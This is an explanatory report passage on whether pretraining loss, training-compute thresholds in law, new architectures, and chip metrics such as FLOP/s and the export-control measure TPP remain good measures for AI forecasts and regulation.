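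GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Almost three years later, GPT-5.2 was little better, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from post-training and reasoning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

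Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. OpenAI's November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), supports this with its finding that models with lower pretraining loss were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Better pretraining can therefore replace some inference compute, because a model that can do more reasoning without writing it out needs fewer written steps. Anthropic's data also support Pachocki's argument. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2.

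This is good evidence for pretraining, but weaker evidence for pretraining compute, because loss also falls when developers find better data or algorithms. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the sudden drop happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity at once. If that is right, the drop is partly a return to the older trend, and extrapolating from the drop would give forecasts that are much too early.

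The acceleration is also missing from two broader capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one hypothesis about why, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Models may differ in how well they turn extra written output into better answers, so loss and measured capability can move at different speeds.

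### Training compute in law

Several laws treat a model as potentially dangerous once its training passes a fixed number of operations. The EU and US thresholds differ tenfold, and they also differ in what they count.

| Measure | Threshold | What it counts | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | All training, including synthetic data generation | Duties began in August 2025 |
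| Biden's executive order, 2023 | $10^{26}$ | Pretraining and post-training | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | The original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10^{26}$ | Training, with a separate rule for distillation | Governor signed it in December 2025, with amendments agreed |

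Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Biden's order required developers to report to the government and set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

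The counting rules alone can decide whether a law applies. Suppose pretraining takes $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, reinforcement learning takes $2 \times 10^{24}$, and generating synthetic data takes a quarter as much as pretraining. Pretraining and reinforcement learning add up to $9 \times 10^{24}$, just below the EU threshold of $10^{25}$, and including the synthetic data raises the total to $1.08 \times 10^{25}$, just above it. If the model also learned from a teacher model that took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, counting that compute too would bring the total to about six times the threshold.

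Lawmakers have adjusted some of these rules. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That rule may miss effective reinforcement learning that uses little compute, such as the step from GPT-4o to o1. California kept Biden's threshold, wrote reinforcement learning into the definition and ordered a yearly review of that definition from 2027. New York's 2025 bill addressed one of the gaps in the usual count by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

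On the rough estimates above, a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cover GPT-4.5 but leave out the more capable GPT-5. It would also leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anthropic could still fall under California's company-wide duties, such as publishing a safety framework, because those apply to any large developer that has trained even one model above the threshold. backslashN worries more about proposed international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters. If $10^{26}$ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train one.

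Lowering the compute threshold would catch more models, and it would be a reasonable response if only algorithms were improving. It wouldn't settle how to count the compute used for a teacher model or a longer chain of thought. Epoch AI still considers thresholds useful because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and auditors can check the amount afterwards. The developers that spend the most will also probably keep producing the most capable models. A threshold can therefore help regulators choose which models to test, but they need the tests to determine how dangerous a model is.

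## What would a new AI architecture do to these forecasts?

An architecture is the basic plan of a neural network, such as the transformer behind today's language models. Judging by the transformer's history, a better architecture would probably move forecast dates a few years earlier and leave compute useful as a metric. Compute would become nearly irrelevant only if the new design needed much less of it than developers already have. Some researchers expect such a design, but nobody has built one.

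### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, attacked Bio Anchors in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks.) It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs $10^{13}$ operations per second and expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Moravec had predicted the metric, supercomputer speed, to within about two years, but he didn't know how that speed would translate into AI capability.

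In Yudkowsky's view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of their computation seriously only because they know less about computation than about energy.

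Bio Anchors allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing power required halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that the makers of AGI would use a different method, not a faster version of the same one. He also pointed out that this halving rate implied 2006 methods would have needed only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to play Go at a professional level. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because nobody had a standard way to get better results from one much larger model.

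The halving rate also implied that a language model built without the transformer could match OpenAI's GPT-2 with about twice the compute. Later evidence supports Yudkowsky here. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was about six times as efficient as LSTMs even at $10^{15}$ FLOP, far below GPT-2's scale. A steady halving rate can therefore badly understate the effect of one change in architecture.

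### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Bio Anchors doesn't assume developers will use its simple training method. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts that the calculation "acts as if" they will train one huge model by trial and error, and thinks they almost certainly won't. He still finds it useful as a rough upper limit. Once developers can afford the brute-force method, they will either use it or have found something cheaper:

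$$R = \min(R_{\text{brute}}, R_{\text{new}}).$$

Here $R$ is the compute that transformative AI requires. A new method can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He would be mildly surprised if it hadn't arrived by 2060. On most subjects that would mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof. He thought the limit could fail if developers lacked training data or practice environments for some crucial task, or if the task was impossible to learn by trial and error. A breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could bring transformative AI much sooner, but he saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years.

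He also answered the comparison with watts. He would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI systems improved reliably as they used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power level. He thought computation had a similar track record.

### The premises behind the dispute

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky mainly disagree about whether the brute-force method would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. If so, $R_{\text{brute}}$ is infinite and sets no upper limit. Karnofsky thought that a design close to GPT's was a strong contender, given enough compute and decades of improvements.

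They also differ on how soon a new approach will arrive. Yudkowsky guessed that a more efficient one would probably appear before 2040. Karnofsky thought it unwise to count on this, because deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

Yudkowsky conceded one inconsistency. He had called the 2050 estimate predictably too late while denying that it was an upper limit. He then clarified that the method provides very little information about dates, and that he expected an earlier date for reasons that don't depend on it.

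Events since then favour Karnofsky on the brute-force method. GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on more pretraining, still improved roughly in line with the scaling trend. This is an imperfect test, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about GPT's exact design and developers have made many changes since 2021.

Yudkowsky has done better on dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, dates beyond the 2040s now come mainly from people who expect present methods to fail. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, and his view now looks too cautious. An upper limit of 2060 may well prove correct, but it doesn't help someone choosing between forecasts of 2028 and 2035.

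A moderate change in design can make a forecast wrong by about one or two years without making the calculation irrelevant, as mixture of experts shows. Yudkowsky named it as the kind of technique that could upset Bio Anchors, though he doubted that it would succeed. It did succeed, and Forethought cites two estimates of its advantage, 7-fold and 20-fold. Effective compute has actually grown 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate a gain of this size brings a forecast date forward by 0.8 to 1.3 years. At the 3.6-fold rate that Bio Anchors expected, it would bring the date forward by 1.5 to 2.3 years.

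### Brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a much bigger change. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that superintelligence will come from AI modelled on how the brain learns, and that language models will never reach it. The interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* describes such a system as based on actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out.

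Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units. He thinks they all run more or less one learning algorithm. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people have used the same design to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a simple and very powerful algorithm exists and that researchers haven't found it yet. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. His earlier post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC of that year could run such a system, after a few years of work on the system's efficiency.

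The largest training runs of 2022 used roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP, so Byrnes's guess implies a requirement of about $10^{22}$. If the record for training compute is now $10^{26}$ FLOP and has grown 3.6-fold a year, it passed $10^{22}$ about seven years ago. Compute trends then couldn't predict the date, which would depend on when someone finds the algorithm. His guess for the date is 5 to 25 years away, later than many forecasts based on language models, because he expects the current approach to fail, even though his system would need far less compute.

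Bio Anchors rules out a new architecture that would need less than $10^{23}$ FLOP, because Cotra reasoned that somebody would already have built such a system. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook valuable ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, for a long time. He also expects language models to be at most a helpful tool in the search for a new kind of AI, though they may contribute more.

Nobody has demonstrated brain-like AI at any scale. Byrnes himself calls existing simulations of the cortex unimpressive toy models, and he bases his compute estimate on his opinions about what the brain computes. The brain is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that researchers will find it soon, since neuroscientists have been looking for decades. But if Byrnes is right that only 0 to 30 person-years of work separate an unimpressive system from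 a superintelligent one, forecasters would get very little warning from a trend in any metric.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Some very small networks have beaten large language models on puzzle tests. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters trained on about 1,000 examples per task. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a current answer and a separate set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes six times, then updates the answer. It runs this cycle three times per round for up to 16 rounds, and training corrects it after each round.

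ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three examples of a change to a coloured grid, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The table gives scores from Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
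| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Training TRM for these puzzles took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so the training used at most about $10^{21}$ FLOP, or 100,000 times less than a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) says that HRM's score challenged the conventional wisdom that reasoning requires massive scale.

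That is true of these puzzles, but the networks did not carry over to general tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. HRM scored 32% on the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those in ARC-AGI-2. It could attempt only puzzles whose identification codes it had seen in training, so the testers had to train it on each puzzle's worked examples, though not its answer. When they trained HRM on the examples from the 400 public test puzzles and left out 560 other puzzles, its score on the public test fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of its skill therefore came from training on the test puzzles' own examples.

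Repeated correction of the answer mattered much more to HRM's score than the architecture did. Going from one round of correction to eight doubled the score. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM when ARC Prize trained it the same way.

TRM also gained little from extra size or computation. On hard Sudoku puzzles, a two-layer version scored 87.4%. A four-layer version with fewer repetitions, which used about the same compute, scored 79.5%, and running the two-layer version for more repetitions lowered its score to about 85%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit, meaning they memorise a small training set instead of learning the rule. The Sudoku version scored zero on mazes, and TRM gives only one fixed answer per question. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) points out that neither network understands natural language. That paper proposes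 adding a recursive block to a large pretrained model, so its approach still relies on the compute used to train the large model.

### Looped transformers

Looped transformers apply the same idea to general language models. They run text through the same block of layers several times. This increases the computation per word without adding parameters. Researchers have tried this at a much larger scale. According to *Truncate or Not?* (2026), the Ouro family of looped models was trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a looped model with 20 billion parameters.

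Looping saves parameters more than compute, because each extra pass takes about as much compute as passing through new layers. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) summarises comparisons at equal training compute, in which looped models did worse at predicting text and recalling facts but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. *Truncate or Not?* found that models with two loops nearly matched the best ordinary models for the same compute, with substantially fewer parameters. Using fewer parameters helps a developer who is short of memory, but it hardly changes a forecast based on compute.

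Looping may give developers a new use for compute. *Parcae* (2026) tested models of 140 million and 370 million parameters and found that, for a model of fixed size, the best number of loops grows as compute to the power 0.40 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.78. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore do best with about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much data.

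Parameter counts are more vulnerable to a change in architecture. Bio Anchors used the number of parameters in a brain-sized model to estimate how many training examples it would need. A looped model that uses each parameter four times can do the same computation with a quarter of the parameters, so the same rule would cut the estimated number of training examples to a quarter. *Parcae* found that data should grow with the number of loops, which suggests that the real saving would be smaller.

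Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning as it works, would be a bigger break with the past. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1999 he expected AGI to learn while thinking, with no separate training phase. Such a system would never have a final total for training compute, so that metric would become meaningless. The tiny networks do a narrow version of this. ARC Prize notes that all their significant task-specific training happens at test time, but they learn only a fixed set of puzzles, which is much more limited than learning a new job.

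### Why compute survived the last change

To support his view, Byrnes cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws that plots LSTMs and transformers on separate curves. He is right that a new architecture can have a new relationship between compute and performance. But after developers switched to the transformer, they used far more compute, because adding it improved performance more than it had before. Yudkowsky makes a related point about support vector machines, an older method. He thinks people could have ruled them out early as a path to AGI because extra compute improved them so little. By that standard, a successor to the transformer should also benefit from large amounts of compute, though it may not need them.

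Finding a successor to the transformer takes compute too, because small tests can undervalue a design that, like the transformer, works best at scale. Someone with a single graphics card could miss such a design. Brain-like AI would be easier to find on a small budget if it needs as little compute as Byrnes thinks. By one estimate, a training run of $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly the computation in a human lifetime, costs about $200,000, which many research groups could afford.

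### How each kind of change moves the date

A new architecture could reduce the compute needed to reach a milestone, increase the gain from each addition of compute, or make something other than compute the bottleneck. Suppose a milestone needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. The table shows how long reaching that level would take at the two growth rates used earlier, assuming the new architecture is available now.

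| Case | Wait at 10.7-fold growth a year | Wait at 3.6-fold growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present architecture | 5.8 years | 10.8 years |
| Requirement 100 times lower | 3.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Twice the return, from a worse start | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| Requirement 100 times lower, but data takes 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |

Like any one-off gain, a lower compute requirement saves less time when compute is growing quickly. It also saves less time if the new architecture is discovered late. At the faster growth rate, an architecture that arrives five years from now would save less than a year, however little compute it needs.

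An architecture with a steeper return to compute saves more when the milestone is further away, but it is harder to recognise early. In the table's example, each tenfold increase in compute helps the new architecture twice as much as the present one, but the new one is one order of magnitude behind at today's largest scale. If $x$ is the number of orders of magnitude above today's largest run, the present architecture's progress is $x$ and the new one's is $2x - 1$. They are equal at $x = 1$, which takes about a year to reach at the faster rate. In a test at a thousandth of today's scale, where $x = -3$, the new architecture would look hopeless because it would score −7 and the present one −3. The transformer was easier to recognise because it was already ahead of LSTMs in small tests.

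With a bottleneck in data, the wait is the longer of the two:

$$t = \max(t_{\text{compute}}, t_{\text{data}}).$$

If gathering enough data takes eight years and compute grows at the faster rate, cutting the compute requirement saves no time. At the slower rate, the same invention saves almost three years, because compute was the tighter limit before it. A data bottleneck is quite plausible. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, so developers will increasingly have to train on the same text more than once.

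A new architecture could also relieve the bottleneck by learning from less experience. Byrnes gives the example of a person who learns to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours. An AI system that learned this quickly would bring the date forward even if it needed just as much compute per example, because developers would no longer have to collect huge amounts of data or build a practice environment for every job.

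## Does a floating-point operation still measure AI hardware?

Peak FLOP/s is still a fairly good guide to how well hardware trains large AI models, but a poor guide to how well it runs them for one user at a time. Compute-based timelines depend on it because forecasters often estimate future training compute from the number of chips, their peak speed and how long they will run. A new kind of chip could therefore make a forecast wrong even if algorithms and network architectures stayed the same.

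### How chipmakers calculate peak speed

A peak speed is usually a calculation rather than a measurement. Kinara, which makes AI chips, describes the usual method. The maker multiplies the clock speed by the number of multiplications and additions the hardware can do at once. A chip with 2,048 multipliers and 2,048 adders running at 1 GHz has a peak of about 4.1 trillion operations per second, or 4.1 TOPS. (Makers tend to say TOPS when the numbers may be integers and FLOP/s when they are floating-point.)

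The chip reaches that speed only if every multiplier and adder is busy on every cycle. In practice they often wait for data from memory or for another part of the chip to finish. Kinara says that some accelerators achieve only 5–10% of their peak, which would be 0.2 to 0.4 TOPS in this example.

Chipmakers also count the same work differently. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, notes that some people count this as one operation and others as two, so the same chip can be rated at 1 or 2 TOPS. Some companies quote speeds that assume sparsity, a way of skipping part of the arithmetic. According to Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), sparsity tends to make networks less accurate and takes extra effort during training.

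### Narrower numbers

Computers use a fixed number of bits to store each value. A 32-bit format can represent about 4.3 billion values, a 16-bit format 65,536, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Neural networks tolerate rounding fairly well, so AI developers moved much of their arithmetic from 32 bits to 16, and then some of it to 8 or 4. Formats with fewer bits need fewer gates and less data movement, so they were one of the remaining ways to get more operations from the same power after Dennard's scaling rules failed.

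The table's measurements of Apple's A19 phone chip come from tzakharko's *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*. The last column is each speed multiplied by the number of bits.

| Operation | Billions per second | Billions × bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit, general units | 1,880 | 60,160 |
| 16-bit, general units | 3,200 | 51,200 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 7,500 | 120,000 |
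| 8-bit integers, matrix units | 13,500 | 108,000 |

The highest speed figure for this chip is seven times the lowest. Part of that difference is a real improvement, because the matrix units do the same 16-bit work 2.3 times as fast as the general ones. The step from 16 to 8 bits is harder to interpret, because the operation count rises by 80% but each operation handles half as many bits.

Developers rarely get the full benefit of a narrower format, since some steps need more precision. Suppose they can move 70% of a training run from 16 bits to 8, at twice the speed. The run then takes

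$$0.3 + \frac{0.7}{2} = 0.65$$

of its original time, so it is 1.54 times as fast on a chip whose peak has doubled. With 4-bit numbers at four times the speed, it would be 2.1 times as fast. If the extra rounding meant that the model needed 10% more training to reach the same quality, the gain would fall to 1.9.

This source of growth will also run out. Going from 32 bits to 4 multiplies FLOP/s by eight if speed rises in proportion, but only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 1. An eightfold gain equals about 0.9 years of growth in a forecast where effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and 1.6 years at 3.6-fold. A forecaster who extends a trend in FLOP/s should therefore check how much of it came from changes of format.

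### When memory sets the speed

A chip can't calculate faster than its memory supplies data. Engineers estimate the effect with the roofline model, named after the shape of its graph:

$$\text{speed} = \min(\text{peak},\; B \times I).$$

$B$ is the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, and $I$ is the number of operations the program does for each byte it reads.

Take a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s that can read 4 trillion bytes per second. It needs 250 operations per byte to stay busy. When a language model writes an answer for one user, it reads each two-byte parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so $I$ is 1. The chip then runs at 4 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.4% of its peak. If it serves 100 users together, it can use each parameter 100 times per reading and runs 100 times as fast. (This ignores the memory that each conversation takes up.)

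| Users served together | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | With twice the peak | With twice the bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Pretraining resembles the bottom row because developers process many thousands of tokens each time the hardware reads the parameters, so peak FLOP/s works reasonably well as a measure for training. But when a single user wants a fast answer, doubling peak FLOP/s does not make the answer arrive sooner.

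Narrower formats look better here than they did in the count of operations. An 8-bit parameter takes one byte instead of two, so the single user gets answers twice as fast even if the chip's peak doesn't change.

Large models also need many chips, which have to exchange results. If each training step takes one second of arithmetic and a quarter of a second of waiting for the links between chips, the chips are busy 80% of the time. Chips with twice the peak speed would cut the step from 1.25 seconds to 0.75, making training 1.67 times as fast rather than twice as fast. Faster links would also shorten the step, but the chips' peak speed doesn't reflect that benefit.

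### Utilisation in real training runs

Model FLOP utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Meta reported 38–43% for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The cloud company CoreWeave reports more than 50% on Nvidia's Hopper chips and puts typical public benchmarks at 35–45%. Less carefully tuned workloads can fall to 10–20%.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take 12 days at full speed, 29 days at 40% utilisation and 58 days at 20%. Anyone who estimates training compute from a count of chips therefore needs an accurate figure for utilisation. Utilisation matters much less for finished runs, since researchers can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data.

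Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so raising it can't move a forecast very far. Even an unachievable rise from 40% to 100% would bring a date forward by less than five months at the faster growth rate, or about nine months at the slower one.

Peak FLOP/s can still miss real gains in AI hardware. A model needs a lot of arithmetic to read a user's question and a lot of memory bandwidth to write the answer. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, presented in 2025, gives these two jobs to different sets of GPUs, each designed for its own job, so the same peak FLOP/s produces more answers.

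### Three metrics for export control

American officials have worked on this measurement problem since the early 1990s, because export rules for powerful computers have to define "powerful". *Back to Bits* (2025) traces three metrics they have used and takes the repeated corrections as evidence that a plain count of operations isn't good enough.

Composite theoretical performance (CTP), a metric dating from 1991, counted millions of theoretical operations per second, adjusted for the width of the numbers. Officials had to keep raising the export limits as computers improved. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set them at 28,000 and 45,000 for different groups of countries. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), the president raised the licensing threshold to 190,000 in 2002. The need to raise the limits did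 not by itself make CTP a bad metric.

CTP no longer ranked computers properly. Cheap processors had gained multimedia circuits that did many short operations at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that counting these operations overstated a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. CTP also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for national security work.

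The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), took 64-bit floating-point speed and multiplied it by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted FLOP/s, which a vector machine reached at a peak of 0.83 trillion FLOP/s and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion. The weights roughly approximated how the two kinds of machine performed on real programs, so APP moved partway from an input metric towards an output metric.

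Officials had considered adding memory or link bandwidth to the formula but decided against it because every alternative was hard to define or needed more of the manufacturers' private data. The countries that agreed on APP used chipmakers' projections for 2007 to set one lower limit. Those projections included an optimistic clock speed of 4 GHz for a dual-core processor, a speed that Intel had already abandoned for the Pentium 4.

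By 2022 the government wanted to control chips for training AI, which do most of their work in number formats shorter than 64 bits. APP ignores operations in those formats because officials decided in 2006 that counting them inflated scores. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic would therefore have an APP of zero.

They therefore multiplied operations per second by the number of bits, a measure they later named total processing performance (TPP):

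$$\text{TPP} = \text{TOPS} \times \text{bits}.$$

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000. If it performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its TPP is still 16,000, so a maker can't raise the score just by switching to a narrower format.

The score depended heavily on which bits were counted, because chips often multiply 8-bit inputs but keep the running total in 32 bits. According to *Back to Bits*, the 2022 version used the wider of the inputs and outputs, and officials soon changed it to the inputs alone. That change lowers the score of the chip above from 64,000 to 16,000. TPP also ignores sparsity.

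The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) named TPP and defined it more clearly, because companies had pointed out several ways to calculate it. The rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers those with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density threshold stops buyers from getting round the rule by using more, smaller chips. For example, an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,800 has a density of 6. If its maker split the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600 and the same density, so the rule would still apply. A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips.

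The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its links to other chips were also fast enough, so a maker could avoid the rule by slowing the links. The National Law Review reports that the 2023 rule dropped this condition.

The 2023 regulations kept APP alongside TPP. They applied APP to whole computers, with a limit of 70 weighted trillion FLOP/s, 93 times the limit set in 2006.

Multiplying by bits is a crude correction. Cadence objects that one 16-bit operation is not equivalent to eight 2-bit ones, though TPP counts them equally. *Back to Bits* proposes measuring how much information about the inputs the output retains. By this measure, a chip that does 4-bit sums with 64-bit circuits gets no credit for the unused width, whereas multiplying by bits would credit it with 16 times the work. The measure could cover analog as well as digital chips, but it would still be an input metric.

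### The rules in late 2026

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists the same two main tests for chips and a separate control on fast memory sold by itself. Officials have since based two more rules on TPP.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports from the United States to China and Macau. Chips such as Nvidia's H200 qualify if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets conditions on American supply, security and independent testing. Officials had rejected bandwidth as an impractical measure twenty years earlier. The new limit covers only DRAM, the main memory of most AI chips. A chip that kept all its data in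 another kind of memory would have a DRAM bandwidth of zero and pass this part of the test, however fast that memory was.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers companies that rent chips instead of buying them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Linked data centres count as one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced.

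Twelve million TPP is 750 of the chips in the example. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ 16-bit operations in a year, just under the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk. In 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, they would perform twice as many and exceed the threshold. Their TPP would be the same in both cases because the export rule, unlike the EU threshold, corrects for the format.

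### Chips that are not GPUs

Farhan Shafiq, a chip engineer, and Katherine Biewer, who works on compute governance, argued in 2026 that FLOP/s and memory bandwidth are becoming poor measures for comparing AI hardware. They say both measures worked while nearly all AI chips were GPUs or similar chips such as Google's TPU. They expect newer designs to have different bottlenecks and follow different trends.

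Their best example is memory. A GPU stores a model in DRAM next to the processor and fetches it piece by piece. Groq's chips hold the data in SRAM, a faster kind of memory on the chip. They can move 150 trillion bytes per second, more than ten times as much as Nvidia's B200, but a chart of external bandwidth would show them at zero. Epoch AI's estimate that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped grows 4.1-fold a year doesn't cover chips like these. In the single-user example, raising bandwidth from 4 trillion to 150 trillion bytes per second would make answers up to 37 times as fast with no change in peak FLOP/s.

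SRAM is fast but expensive, because it takes up a lot of space on a chip. If each chip held half a gigabyte, a model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters would need 200 chips just to store its parameters. Cerebras addresses this problem by making one enormous chip from a whole silicon wafer, which required a special manufacturing process. Taalas goes further and builds a particular model into the circuits. FLOP/s is an odd measure for such a product, since the buyer can't use the operations for anything else.

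Shafiq and Biewer also cite FuriosaAI, whose chips work on larger blocks of data than an ordinary matrix multiplication. They conclude that an operation on these chips is a different unit of work from an operation on a GPU. That seems too strong, because both chips perform the same multiplications and additions. The advantage they describe is more computation for each piece of data fetched, which the roofline model already represents as a higher $I$. This is a reason to measure achieved speed instead of peak speed, but not to stop counting operations.

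Their argument about power is stronger. Chips that compute close to their memory, such as d-Matrix's, could do more work with the same electricity. A forecast that treats available power as the limit on AI and assumes Nvidia's expected efficiency would then underestimate AI's growth.

New designs may also become cheaper to develop. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. An AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. This is only one step in chip design, but such savings would help small makers of specialised hardware the most.

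### How much the new chips could change a forecast

So far the commercial evidence is mainly about inference. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology, which Shafiq and Biewer read as a partial bet against its own GPUs. The deal could equally be a way for Nvidia to sell both technologies. In May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly discussing buying SRAM-based chips from Fractile, also for inference.

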